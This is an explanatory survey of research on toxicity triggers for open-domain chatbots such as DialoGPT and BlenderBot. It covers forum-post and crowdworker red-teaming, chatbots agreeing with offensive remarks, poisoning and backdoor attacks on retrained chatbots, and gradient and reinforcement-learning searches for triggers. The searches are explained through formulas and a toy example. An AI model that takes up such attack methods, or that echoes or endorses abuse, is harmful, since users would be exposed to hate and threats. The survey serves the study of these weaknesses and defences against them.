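# Toxicity triggers against open-domain chatbots such as DialoGPT and BlenderBot

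## What is a toxicity trigger, and which chatbots was it used against?

A toxicity trigger is a message, or part of a message, that makes a chatbot answer with insults, hate or threats. Between about 2018 and 2023, researchers searched for such messages in open-domain chatbots, which are models that converse on any topic. In *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022) give an invented example in which a chatbot mentions a trip to the zoo, the user says they hate animals, and the chatbot replies that it hates animals too and wants to kill them.

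The user's remark is rather sour, but it fits the conversation, and the user doesn't ask for anything violent. Researchers in this area call the remark the query, the chatbot's reply the response, and the two together a turn. The chatbot under attack is the victim chatbot. The remark about animals reads naturally, but some triggers are garbled strings of word fragments. Others are questions that look entirely harmless, and some work only after several turns.

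### DialoGPT and BlenderBot

Two families of chatbots recur as targets in the experiments, and anyone could download either. Microsoft released DialoGPT in 2019. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (*DialoGPT*, 2019) built it by further training GPT-2, OpenAI's general-purpose text generator, on 147 million conversation-like exchanges posted on Reddit between 2005 and 2017. They made three sizes, usually called small, medium and large, with 117, 345 and 762 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Before training, they removed every exchange whose reply contained a phrase from a large blocklist of offensive phrases, and they left out many Reddit communities that they expected to be offensive.

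DialoGPT's makers knew that this did not remove all toxicity from the model. They held back the code that generates replies because of occasional toxic outputs, and they warned that the model might express agreement with unethical or offensive statements. This happens in the zoo dialogue, where the user voices a dislike and the chatbot agrees and goes further. The makers said they released the model partly so that other researchers could study such failures.

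Facebook AI Research released BlenderBot a few months later. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, trained it in two stages. The first stage used 1.5 billion Reddit comments. Their filtering rules removed known bots, links, non-English forums and overlong posts, but no rule specifically targeted offensive language. The second stage, fine-tuning, used four much smaller collections of dialogue written by paid crowdworkers, who had explicit instructions to avoid toxic and biased language. In one collection, the workers play characters getting to know each other. In another, a listener responds with empathy to a personal story. The third consists of conversations about a Wikipedia topic, and the last blends the three skills.

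Roller and colleagues built BlenderBot in three sizes, with 90 million, 2.7 billion and 9.4 billion parameters. The attack studies also used a version with about 400 million parameters (360 million by one count). Its makers distilled it from the 2.7-billion-parameter model by training a smaller network to imitate the larger one.

Roller and colleagues gave the 90-million-parameter model Reddit threads to answer and ran a classifier of unsafe language over its replies. After training on Reddit alone, the classifier flagged 17.8% of them, close to the 18.5% it flagged among replies by human posters. After fine-tuning, the second stage of training, the figure fell to 9.5%. Roller and colleagues did not expect cleaner data to eliminate unsafe replies. They observed that generative models tend to copy their input, so an unsafe message from a user could still provoke an unsafe reply. They proposed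 an optional safety layer, a classifier that checks replies before the user reads them, but acknowledged that it would miss some unsafe replies.

Neither DialoGPT nor BlenderBot had the refusal training that developers gave to later assistants, in which a model learns to decline harmful requests. An attacker who got an insult out of DialoGPT had found an input for which an insult was a likely continuation, and did not have to overcome a trained refusal.

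### From the dialogue history to a reply

Both chatbots write a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. DialoGPT joins all the earlier turns into a single long text and continues it. If the tokens of the history are $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and those of the reply are $x_{m+1}, \dots, x_N$, the model gives the reply $T$ after the history $S$ the probability

$$p(T \mid S) = \prod_{n=m+1}^{N} p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1}).$$

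Each factor depends on everything before it, including the user's latest message. Changing one word in the query can therefore change the probability of every word in the reply, and trigger searches exploit this.

BlenderBot has a different architecture, called sequence-to-sequence. One part of the network, the encoder, turns the conversation history into a set of internal representations, and another, the decoder, uses these to generate the reply. Roller and colleagues trained BlenderBot on short stretches of conversation, capping the history at 128 tokens, or perhaps a hundred English words.

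The network outputs only probabilities, and a separate procedure called the decoding method picks the words. Beam search extends a fixed number of partial replies with every token in the vocabulary, keeps the highest-scoring results, and repeats this until it has a complete reply of high probability. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, usually from a shortlist of the most likely ones. Beam search always gives the same reply to the same history, so a given trigger either works or fails. With sampling, the trigger works in some fraction of attempts, and an attacker who fails can try again.

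Microsoft published the trained DialoGPT network without a decoder, so each research team had to supply one. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) attacked the medium DialoGPT and three sizes of BlenderBot, using beam search throughout. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, used sampling to generate the example dialogues they printed. Model size also varied between studies, as Mehrabi and colleagues ran their experiments on the small DialoGPT. A success rate therefore applies to a network of a particular size with a particular decoding method, a detail that reports of "DialoGPT's" vulnerability can easily hide.

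### Scores and the four kinds of exchange

These studies produce too many replies for people to judge individually, so they leave most of the judging to a toxicity classifier, a model that scores a text between 0 and 1. The most common is Google's Perspective API, and researchers usually call a text toxic if it scores 0.5 or more. The studies also use Toxic-bert, an open model from the company Unitary, and the safety classifier in ParlAI, Facebook's toolkit for dialogue research. Mehrabi and colleagues found that Toxic-bert is the least sensitive of the three and the ParlAI classifier the most, so the same reply can count as a success for the attacker under one classifier and a failure under another.

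Every exchange falls into one of four categories, based on the query's score and the response's score. Si and colleagues introduced these categories to sort the results of a large measurement. They sampled a million comments from the politics board of the forum 4chan, known for its toxicity, and used them as queries. The exchanges with the 90-million-parameter BlenderBot divided as follows.

| Query | Response | Share of all exchanges |
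|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Toxic | 3.17% |
| Toxic | Non-toxic | 24.98% |
| Non-toxic | Toxic | 5.21% |
| Non-toxic | Non-toxic | 66.64% |

The third row gives the non-toxic-to-toxic rate, which is the share of all exchanges in which a non-toxic query drew a toxic reply. Most of the interest in triggers centres on this rate, because a filter that checks only what users write would let those queries through. In this sample it exceeds the toxic-to-toxic rate because there were far more non-toxic queries than toxic ones. Non-toxic queries therefore accounted for most of the toxic replies, although each was less likely to draw one (about 7% of the time, against about 11% for a toxic query).

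The categories also depend on a sharp cutoff. A query that scores 0.49 is non-toxic and one that scores 0.51 is toxic, though few readers could tell them apart. The remark about hating animals belongs in the first row or the third depending on whether a classifier scores it above or below the cutoff.

### What the attacker can reach

Attacks differ in how much access to the chatbot they require. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's parameters and gradients, and use them to calculate how changing the query would change the probability of a toxic reply. Mehrabi and colleagues start from a white-box search for words that raise the probability the model assigns to a set of toxic texts. An attacker with black-box access can only send queries and read responses, as any customer of a commercial chatbot can. Si and colleagues assume only black-box access. DialoGPT and BlenderBot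 were public, so researchers could get white-box access to them, which an attacker would not have to a company's private model.

Tests of these attacks can also be closed-world, run on the chatbot used to build the attack, or open-world, run on a chatbot that had no part in building it. Si and colleagues collected queries that had set off toxic replies from the 90-million-parameter BlenderBot and from TwitterBot (a larger ParlAI model fine-tuned on Twitter conversations), then trained a generator to produce more queries like them. They tried the new queries on those two chatbots as a closed-world test, and tried the ones derived from TwitterBot on the two larger BlenderBots and DialoGPT as an open-world test.

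The open-world setting is closer to a real attack. A company that runs a chatbot is likely to limit how often a user can query it, so an attacker would search for triggers by trial and error on another model, then use the finished list on the chatbot. How open the setting is depends on how much the two models have in common. TwitterBot has the same basic design as BlenderBot and shares its Reddit pre-training, so the two may well have the same weaknesses. DialoGPT comes from another company and has a different architecture, so it is a better test of whether a trigger transfers, although it was also trained on Reddit.

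### Tay, Luda and attacks on training

Si and colleagues cite two failures as evidence that people bring out toxic behaviour in chatbots that are already in public use. In 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot named Tay on Twitter, where it could reply to other users, and discontinued it after it began to post racist and otherwise toxic comments. In 2021 the operator of Luda, a South Korean companion chatbot for everyday conversation, suspended it over hateful speech and sexual discrimination.

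In *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots*, Cheruvu, Weeks and colleagues (2023) object to the earlier work that it is unclear how specially crafted queries harm ordinary users, who never send them. This objection is strong for garbled strings, which no ordinary user would type, but much weaker for fluent triggers like the remark about animals. Mehrabi and colleagues point out that regular users may type such triggers by accident, and that even a modest success rate becomes a serious risk once a chatbot has many users. Si and colleagues add that an operator can run the same queries to audit a chatbot before release.

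A toxicity trigger acts on a finished model without changing its parameters. Cheruvu and colleagues studied attacks on training instead. They argue that Tay was such a case, because it learned from its conversations with users, so hostile users could change how it spoke to everyone else. In their own experiments, malicious agents posed as users of a chatbot that its operator periodically retrains on recent dialogues, and fed it toxic remarks, an attack they call toxicity injection. At the highest of three injection rates, 30%, the retrained BlenderBot gave toxic replies to 7.6% of clean queries, against 22% for BART, a general language model that they had turned into a chatbot. A backdoor is a narrower version of the attack, in which the agents pair toxic remarks with a chosen phrase so that the retrained chatbot turns toxic only when that phrase appears. At the 30% rate, the planted phrase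 drew toxic replies from BART about 90% of the time, while BlenderBot gave them at most 7% of the time at any rate they tried. The backdoor literature also calls the planted phrase a "trigger", but there the attacker creates the weakness and knows the phrase in advance, whereas someone looking for a toxicity trigger in DialoGPT or BlenderBot has to discover a weakness that ordinary training left behind.

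## Which inputs make these chatbots reply with toxic text, and why?

Researchers can look for these weaknesses without a search algorithm, either by sending a chatbot a huge number of messages that people have already written and seeing which ones draw toxic replies, or by paying people to provoke it. Both methods show that offensive messages draw toxic replies more reliably than inoffensive ones. Both also find toxic replies to inoffensive messages, and these replies are harder to explain.

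### A million posts from each forum

Si and colleagues collected a million posts from 4chan's politics board, /pol/, and a million comments from each of four Reddit communities (funny, movies, politics and worldnews). They kept only posts and comments of 5 to 20 words and sent each one as a single query, with no earlier conversation, to the 90-million-parameter BlenderBot and to TwitterBot, which has more than 700 million parameters. They used the Perspective API to score the toxicity of both the queries and the replies.

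| Source of queries | Chatbot | Non-toxic query, toxic reply (share of all exchanges) | Toxic query, toxic reply (share of all exchanges) | Chance of a toxic reply to a non-toxic query | Chance of a toxic reply to a toxic query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /pol/ | BlenderBot | 5.21% | 3.17% | 7.3% | 11.3% |
| /pol/ | TwitterBot | 2.68% | 4.30% | 3.7% | 15.3% |
| Reddit, four communities | BlenderBot | 0.45–0.97% | 0.51–1.04% | 0.5–1.2% | 4.0–6.5% |
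| Reddit, four communities | TwitterBot | 0.84–1.46% | 1.04–2.09% | 1.0–1.7% | 8.1–13.1% |

The last two columns are calculated by dividing the published shares. On every source, both chatbots were more likely to give a toxic reply after a toxic query than after a non-toxic one. On Reddit, they were about six to eight times as likely to do so. On /pol/, TwitterBot was four times as likely and BlenderBot only about one and a half times as likely.

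BlenderBot gave toxic replies to 7.3% of non-toxic /pol/ posts, at least six times its rate for non-toxic comments from any of the Reddit communities. The toxicity score of the query therefore can't be the only factor. Some /pol/ posts may be hostile in ways that the Perspective API misses. They may also be very different from the polite conversation BlenderBot was fine-tuned on, whereas TwitterBot's fine-tuning on tweets had exposed it to ruder language. Si and colleagues similarly suggest that the two chatbots are sensitive to different input data.

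The topic of a comment may also affect whether the reply is toxic. Comments from the politics community drew more toxic replies from both chatbots than comments from the funny community, even though their average toxicity score was slightly lower (0.243 against 0.262). This was true for both toxic and non-toxic comments. BlenderBot gave toxic replies to 1.2% of the non-toxic comments from the politics community and 0.6% of those from the funny community.

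### Questions, sensitive topics and generic wording

Si and colleagues counted the words and phrases in the non-toxic queries from /pol/ that had triggered toxic replies from BlenderBot. The most frequent words concerned race, gender and politics. Many of the most frequent three-word phrases looked like parts of questions, and a count of the queries' final characters also suggested that questions were common. The researchers concluded that queries are more likely to trigger toxic replies when they raise sensitive topics or are phrased as questions.

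These counts alone can't establish that. /pol/ is a politics board, so political words will be frequent in almost any sample from it, including the queries that failed. Judging the role of questions would likewise require knowing how common they are among the non-toxic queries that got harmless replies, and Si and colleagues don't give that figure. ToxicBuddy, the query generator they built from the successful queries, tests the idea more directly.

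The evidence on topics is better because *Nice Try, Kiddo* (2020) compares replies to tweets about Black Lives Matter and MeToo with replies to tweets about veganism and working from home. Using human annotation as well as classifiers, the study found personal attacks in both DialoGPT's and people's replies, with more on the topics that concern marginalised groups. The human annotation matters because the Perspective API is biased against text that mentions such groups, as Si and colleagues acknowledge. Part of the topic effect in their own data could therefore come from the scoring.

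They also sorted the successful queries into 100 clusters of similar meaning and found that the clusters with the mildest queries tended to have the most toxic replies. Every query in that analysis had already drawn a toxic reply, so the pattern concerns only how toxic the reply was once a query had worked. Mild queries work less often, as the table above shows.

One of the mild clusters contained generic questions, such as what somebody meant by something. In one example, the user asks what a well-known television cartoon meant, and BlenderBot replies that it was a joke and then adds an antisemitic remark. The query scored 0.058 for toxicity and the reply 0.753. Si and colleagues suggest that when a generic question contains a rare token, the model may have little information to base a reply on and so produce more or less random tokens, some of which are toxic. They also suggest that an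 attacker could exploit this by putting rare words into a generic question.

The three examples that Si and colleagues print from the cluster don't support this very well. One contains no unusual word, another names the cartoon, which Reddit users surely discuss often, and the third names a mass murderer. The reply to that one, that the user is going to die, looks more like an association with the name than like noise. All three replies are grammatical and take roughly the form that the question calls for. The printed replies that do look garbled, with the word "goodbye" repeated several times, follow questions made of ordinary words. Three examples can't settle the matter, and Si and colleagues did not run the obvious experiment, which is to keep the question fixed, swap in names of different frequency and count the toxic replies.

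The decoding method may have played a part too. Si and colleagues required every reply to be at least ten tokens long. "It was a joke" would have been a complete answer to the cartoon question, and the antisemitic remark came after it. The repeated goodbyes also look like a result of forcing the model to continue after a complete reply. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) ran DialoGPT with and without a minimum length of 20 tokens. On Reddit conversations, the minimum cut the share of replies that a safety classifier flagged from 21.4% to 10.0%. On polite conversations between crowdworkers, it raised the share from 4.4% to 7.9%. A length rule can therefore roughly halve or nearly double the measured toxicity of the same network, and forcing longer replies in a harmless exchange can apparently increase toxicity.

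### People paid to provoke a chatbot

Instead of using ready-made posts, which were never aimed at a chatbot, Xu and colleagues at Facebook AI Research hired crowdworkers to talk naturally with one while trying to goad it into saying something offensive. They wanted to see what a determined person could do. They called the resulting dataset Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and used it mainly to train a better safety classifier. Each conversation had 14 messages, seven from each side, with the human going first. After every reply, the worker marked it as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, estimated what share of the population would find it so. Three other people then checked the labels.

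The collection holds 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive. The chatbots wrote about a third of those, so roughly a quarter of all chatbot messages were offensive. In 79% of the conversations, the worker got at least one offensive reply. That figure covers ten chatbots, including several with safety measures and one that Xu and colleagues deliberately made hostile. The ordinary BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters gave offensive replies 29% of the time, and DialoGPT did so 47% of the time. Xu and colleagues warn against ranking the chatbots by these numbers, because the workers differed in skill and improved during the collection.

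Workers tended to begin with swearing and other obvious abuse. Existing classifiers already caught this, so Xu and colleagues rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive topics. The workers then sent fewer offensive messages and got more offensive replies. The odds that the independent checkers would judge a reply offensive rose by about a fifth. The odds doubled according to the workers' own labels, so the workers were readier than the checkers to judge a reply offensive.

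A separate group of annotators sorted the workers' offensive messages and found hate speech and implicit offensiveness more often than personal attacks or profanity. In 42% of conversations, at least three of the human's seven messages were offensive or inappropriately probing. The chatbots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages and to 12.9% of messages that were safe in themselves.

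Workers got better at eliciting offensive replies as they completed more conversations, and those who chose to continue had been better than average from the start. Within each conversation, the odds of an offensive reply rose by about 15% with every message. Xu and colleagues believe this happened because workers were discovering the weak points of the particular chatbot they were talking to. The growing history could also explain the rise, because the chatbot conditions its replies on the earlier messages, and many of those were offensive by the later part of the conversation.

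*Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) compares some of these conversations with other kinds of input. The study gave several chatbots 180 inputs of each of four kinds and counted the replies flagged by at least one of three tools (a list of offensive words, ParlAI's safety classifier and the Perspective API). For comparison, it included Kuki, an older style of chatbot that runs largely on hand-written rules.

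| Input | BlenderBot, 90 million | BlenderBot, 2.7 billion | DialoGPT | Kuki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite chat between crowdworkers | 1.1% | 2.8% | 8.9% | 6.1% |
| Tweets | 16.7% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 9.4% |
| Offensive messages | 18.9% | 28.3% | 44.4% | 26.7% |
| Adversarial conversations from Xu and colleagues | 19.4% | 23.3% | 19.4% | 9.4% |

BlenderBot almost never gives toxic replies in the kind of conversation it was fine-tuned on, but it does so for about one in six ordinary tweets. Some of the tweets may be offensive themselves, but the increase is large enough to suggest that a low toxicity rate on polite test conversations poorly predicts how a chatbot will behave in public.

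Surprisingly, the adversarial conversations were less effective than plain abuse against DialoGPT. The study suggests that either the chatbot or the tools missed their subtler language. Human ratings suggest it was the tools. Xu and colleagues had people judge replies to the same 180 conversations, with the same minimum reply length, and the judges objected to 38% of DialoGPT's replies and 45% of those from the larger BlenderBot. Many of the objections were mild, but even without the replies that the judges thought fewer than one person in ten would mind, the figures are about 28% and 27%, still higher than what the tools found.

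### Agreeing with an offensive statement

A reply can be offensive without containing an offensive word. If a user insults a group of people and the chatbot says "I know, right?", a classifier that checks only the reply won't flag it. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) set out to measure how often this happens.

They collected 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019. Half were random, and half ended in a comment that a classifier had rated as offensive. They had the medium-sized version of DialoGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger text generator, each write the next reply in every thread. Five crowdworkers read each thread and marked which comments were offensive, and whether each comment agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral towards the ones before it. A comment counted as offensive, or as agreeing, if at least two of the five said so.

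Reddit users agreed with 41.6% of offensive comments and 12.9% of safe ones. Baheti and colleagues suspect that most people who dislike an offensive comment don't answer it, so the replies come disproportionately from people who support it. A chatbot trained on those replies learns nothing from the people who didn't answer. DialoGPT and GPT-3 showed the same tendency more weakly, and were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

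The labels behind these rates are rough. The crowdworkers' agreement on stance, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was only 0.22, and 0.18 on the chatbots' replies. About a quarter of DialoGPT's replies were ungrammatical or made no sense in context, which makes their stance hard to label. The combined labels did match a careful annotator's well on a sample of 40 threads. In an automatic count over 5 million threads, Reddit users also agreed about three times as often with offensive comments, so the human pattern is fairly secure, but there is less evidence for the chatbots' twofold ratio.

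Most of the offensive replies were offensive in their own right, so agreement was only part of the problem. DialoGPT wrote 179 offensive replies in 2,000 attempts, and GPT-3 wrote 389. Only 3.4% of DialoGPT's offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 66.5% of those by Reddit users. The blocklist that Microsoft applied to DialoGPT's training data seems to have removed most of the profanity but left the model able to insult people without it.

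### Agreement, copying or imitation

The studies suggest that a chatbot may give a toxic reply because it agrees with whatever the user says, copies words from the query, or imitates the hostile replies in its Reddit training data. Most examples fit more than one of these explanations. In one of the adversarial conversations, the user says that old people are gross, and DialoGPT's whole reply repeats the insult. That could be copying, agreement, or imitation, since Reddit users might well have written the same thing.

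In another of these conversations, the user says that they go to the park to steal from people who aren't looking, and both DialoGPT and the larger BlenderBot reply that this sounds like fun. Neither repeats any of the user's words about stealing, so copying can't explain these replies. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* calls this tendency to agree with the user the "yea-sayer" effect.

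The best evidence that copying alone can produce toxic replies comes from Kuki, whose rules draw little on Reddit. When all three tools flagged one of its replies, Kuki had often repeated some or all of the user's message. This evidence is anecdotal and rests on very few cases, since all three flagged only four of Kuki's 180 replies to offensive messages. Xu and colleagues also report that their models frequently copy the input, but they don't say how many toxic replies result.

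Experiments with training data provide evidence that chatbots learn toxic replies by imitation. Xu and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters from scratch on Reddit. With the full data, a safety classifier flagged 15.9% of the replies to Reddit conversations. The share fell to 5.8% when they removed every training example in which a classifier had flagged either the reply or the messages before it. Classifiers did both the cleaning and the scoring, which probably exaggerates the drop, but a drop that large is hard to explain unless the models had been learning hostility from the data.

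Cleaner data did not stop chatbots from agreeing with offensive comments, however. Baheti and colleagues had annotators compare replies to 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment. The 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot, which was fine-tuned to be polite, gave offensive replies 13.6% of the time, compared with 26.0% for DialoGPT. But BlenderBot agreed with the offensive comment more often, in 26.0% of its replies compared with 21.2% of DialoGPT's. It also disagreed twice as often, and more of its replies made sense, so part of the difference may be that a more coherent chatbot agrees and disagrees more often. Because every thread ended in an offensive comment, the comparison can't show whether BlenderBot agrees more with offensive comments than with harmless ones.

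A second comparison uses only DialoGPT. Baheti and colleagues trained it further on Reddit threads whose last reply a classifier had judged safe. On a test set of 500 offensive threads, the share of offensive replies fell from 29.6% to 16.0%, while agreement rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. When they selected training replies that were both safe and neutral in stance, agreement fell to 9.0%. Their stance classifier was weak and tended to miss agreement, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the direction matches what the annotators found for BlenderBot. The models seem to learn agreement from their training data too, and at least as much from polite conversation as from rude conversation.

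This would explain why fine-tuning helped BlenderBot in ordinary use but not under attack. Xu and colleagues compared the 2.7-billion-parameter model before and after fine-tuning for politeness. On Reddit conversations, the share of flagged replies fell by almost half, as it had for the 90-million-parameter model. On the adversarial conversations, human judges accepted 57.2% of the replies before fine-tuning and 55.0% after it. The workers supplied the offensive content themselves, and the model's replies went along with it about as often after fine-tuning as before.

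Agreement and copying both require something offensive in the conversation, so they can't explain toxic replies to neutral questions. When a user asked BlenderBot whether it had a least favourite country, it replied that it lived in the United States and hated it there. The question invites a dislike but contains no insult to copy or claim to endorse. The most likely source is therefore associations learned in training, although none of these studies traced such a reply to specific training examples.

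## How does a search over words find a trigger?

An attacker with white-box access can start from a meaningless string and use the model's gradients to improve it one token at a time. This search can find triggers that nobody has thought to write, which would not turn up in forum posts or come from crowdworkers.

### Words have no in-between values

This kind of search is easy with images but harder with text. A pixel's brightness is a number, so an attacker can compute the gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes as each pixel changes, and shift every pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attack. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and the gradient describes the effect of small changes to those numbers. But an attacker can only type real tokens, and a slightly shifted embedding almost never matches one.

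He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models*, searched for inputs that would make a small technical-support chatbot give particular replies. They first optimised the input embeddings directly, without requiring them to match real words, and found a solution for 95% of 500 ordinary replies and 7.2% of 1,000 malicious ones. With a penalty that pushed the embeddings towards real words, the figures were 63.4% and 1.7%. When He and Glass then replaced each embedding with that of the closest real word, both figures fell to zero. The replacement changed each embedding very little, but the differences built up as the network processed the sentence.

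Trying every string is hopeless too. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are more than $10^{28}$ possible strings of six.

### Estimating what a swap would gain

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) searches only real tokens, using the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible swap and then making the most promising one. It attacks a classifier that sorts news stories by subject. In one example, changing a single letter moves a story from world news to science and technology.

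Let $F$ be the quantity that the attacker wants to raise, $e$ the embedding of the current token at some position, and $e'$ the embedding of a possible replacement. If $F$ were a straight slope around $e$, then

$$F(e') \approx F(e) + (e' - e)\cdot \nabla_e F,$$

so the estimated gain from the swap is $(e' - e)\cdot \nabla_e F$. One forward run of the model gives $F$ and one backward run gives the gradient. After that, each candidate costs only a dot product (multiply matching numbers and add up), whereas an exact answer would need a new run of the model for every token in the vocabulary.

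Ebrahimi and colleagues write the same estimate using one-hot vectors, which have a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ subtracts 1 at $a$'s place and adds 1 at $b$'s, so the estimated change is $\partial F/\partial x_b - \partial F/\partial x_a$. The two versions agree because the model gets the embedding by multiplying the one-hot vector by a fixed matrix.

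### The universal adversarial trigger

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) used this estimate to look for a short token sequence that would work in front of any input. The paper called such a sequence a universal adversarial trigger (UAT) and tested the idea on several kinds of language model, including GPT-2, the basis of DialoGPT.

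The attacker first picks the trigger's length. Longer triggers are more effective, but shorter ones are easier to hide. The search then needs a starting string. For GPT-2, Wallace and colleagues used the token "a" repeated six times. Other starting strings led to similar scores, so a model probably has many effective triggers.

Next, the attacker needs an objective. The attacker collects a set $\mathcal{Y}$ of toxic texts and looks for the trigger $t$ that makes them most likely. Mehrabi and colleagues write the objective as

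$$F(t) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log P(y_i \mid t, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

The inner sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model writes the whole text $y$ after the trigger, and the outer sum adds these logarithms over all the texts. Wallace and colleagues print a slightly different formula, which minimises the sum of $\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of each target token. Both formulas favour triggers that make the target tokens more likely, but the summed log-probability is most sensitive to changes in the least likely tokens, while the printed formula is most sensitive to changes in the most likely ones.

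At first, $\mathcal{Y}$ consisted of racist tweets, and non-racist tweets placed after the trigger stood in for whatever a user might type. The researchers later got similar results from just thirty racist statements they wrote themselves, with no user text.

The search then works through the trigger from left to right. At each position, it estimates the gain for every token in the vocabulary and shortlists the 100 best. It runs the model with each of these in place, keeps the one with the best actual score, and moves on. One pass over six positions therefore tests 600 triggers instead of about 300,000. The search repeats these passes until no replacement improves the objective. The result may not be the best possible trigger, since changing two tokens at once might still improve it.

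### A toy example

Suppose that the trigger is one token long, that embeddings have only two dimensions, and that the filler token sits at $(0,0)$. Suppose also that the objective happens to be

$$F(x,y) = -20 - (x-2)^2 - (y-1)^2.$$

The attacker doesn't know this formula but can run the model to get the value and the gradient at any token. At the filler token, the value is $-25$ and the gradient is $(4,2)$. The vocabulary has three other tokens.

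| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated gain | Objective after the swap | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cloud | (1, 1) | 4 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 6 | −21 | 4 |
| paper | (4, 1) | 4 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 18 | −24 | 1 |
| seven | (−1, 1) | 4 × (−1) + 2 × 1 = −2 | −29 | −4 |

The estimate ranks "paper" first because the gradient only describes the slope near the current token and "paper" is far enough away to overshoot the peak. With a shortlist of two, the search tests both "paper" and "cloud" and swaps in "cloud".

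On the next pass, the gradient at "cloud" is $(2,0)$. The estimated gain for "paper" is now 6, but when tested, it lowers the objective from $-21$ to $-24$. Going back to the filler token would lower it too, so the search stops. The true peak is at $(2,1)$, which an attacker working on an image could have moved to directly, but no token is there.

### The trigger for GPT-2

Wallace and colleagues ran the search on the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. It produced six word fragments that make no sense together, one of them the name of a racial group. They generated 100 texts after this trigger, labelled them by hand, and found explicitly racist statements in 63%. The rate was only 2% when the prompt was the group's name alone, so the other fragments accounted for most of the effect. GPT-2 also produced abusive text when they replaced the name with another group's.

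They also report that 98% of the texts were "racial and/or offensive". This figure is less useful because it includes texts that mention race without being offensive. The breakdown also contains a mistake, as its four categories add up to 110%.

The trigger worked nearly as well on the 345-million-parameter GPT-2, where 58% of the texts were explicitly racist. This was an easy open-world test because the two models are different sizes of the same system. A harder test would be whether the trigger works in front of any input, as the word "universal" implies. For GPT-2, Wallace and colleagues give a few examples in which a user's words follow the trigger, but all their percentages come from the trigger alone.

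### Searching a chatbot for listed replies

He and Glass had run a similar search on chatbots a year earlier. For each sentence on a list of malicious replies, they looked for an input that would make the chatbot produce it. The chatbots were LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time, and were far smaller than DialoGPT. He and Glass trained them on support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, recorded telephone conversations (Switchboard), and film subtitles (OpenSubtitles). Speakers in the first two datasets are mostly friendly, while the subtitles contain plenty of abuse.

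The list began with 200 sentences, such as orders to shut up, and He and Glass extended it to 1,000 by adding words like "oh" and "well". For each sentence, the search started from random words and went through the input one position at a time. At each position, it used the gradient to shortlist 100 words and tested each one. It stopped after a pass without improvement, or after 50 passes. They repeated the search from ten different starts.

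He and Glass defined success in several ways. Under the strictest definition, the chatbot must give exactly the listed reply under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word. The other definitions apply to sampling and compare the listed reply with the replies people gave in the test data. The listed reply counts as a hit if its words are on average at least as probable as the words of those human replies or, in a stricter version, if every word reaches that level. They also repeated the search while requiring the input to look like an ordinary message. The table gives the share of the 1,000 malicious replies that the search hit, for the version of the network that was easier to manipulate.

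| Training data | Exact reply, greedy decoding | Every word probable enough | Average word probable enough | Average word probable enough, ordinary-looking input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu support chat | 0% | 16.7% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| Switchboard telephone calls | 0% | 0.1% | 20.8% | 19.6% |
| OpenSubtitles | 6.6% | 29.4% | 73.5% | 60.8% |

He and Glass tested whether the zeros were due to a weak search by running it on 500 harmless replies that the Ubuntu chatbot had already given to real messages, so a working input was known to exist for each. The search found one for 82.8% of them. It therefore misses some inputs, but too few to explain its complete failure on a thousand malicious replies.

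In the high figures on the right, a malicious reply counts if it is at least as probable as a particular human reply. That probability is tiny, because there are countless ways to answer a message. On the Ubuntu data, the required level is about 2% per word, so a four-word threat that only just reaches it would turn up about three times in a billion attempts, counting the marker that ends the reply as a fifth word. The 57.7% is therefore not the rate at which users would see such threats. The result is still worrying, because nothing in the training pushed them below the level of a normal answer.

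He and Glass traced one of the threats, in which the chatbot says it will kill the user, to the way Ubuntu users talk, since they often discuss killing processes and sometimes joke about killing each other. More than 70% of the malicious replies that passed the every-word test with an ordinary-looking input appear nowhere in the Ubuntu training data, so the chatbot had put them together from harmless material. He and Glass blame a training procedure that gives a model only examples of what to say.

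### Learning to write queries without the victim's gradients

Gradient searches don't work on a company's private model. Liu, Derr and colleagues (2020), in *Chat as Expected*, instead trained a second network to write queries by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The writer network produces a query one token at a time, the victim replies, and a reward measures how close the reply came to the goal. If $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the writer adds token $a$ to the partial query $s$, then training adjusts the writer's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

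$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t^i, a_t^i)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^i \mid s_t^i),$$

where $N$ is the number of queries in a round, $T$ is their length and $R$ is the reward. Choices that earned a high reward become more likely. The only gradient here is that of the writer, which belongs to the attacker. To judge a half-written query, Liu and colleagues had the writer finish it five times and averaged the rewards. They had first trained the writer on about 1.9 million sentences from Twitter, so its queries are mostly readable.

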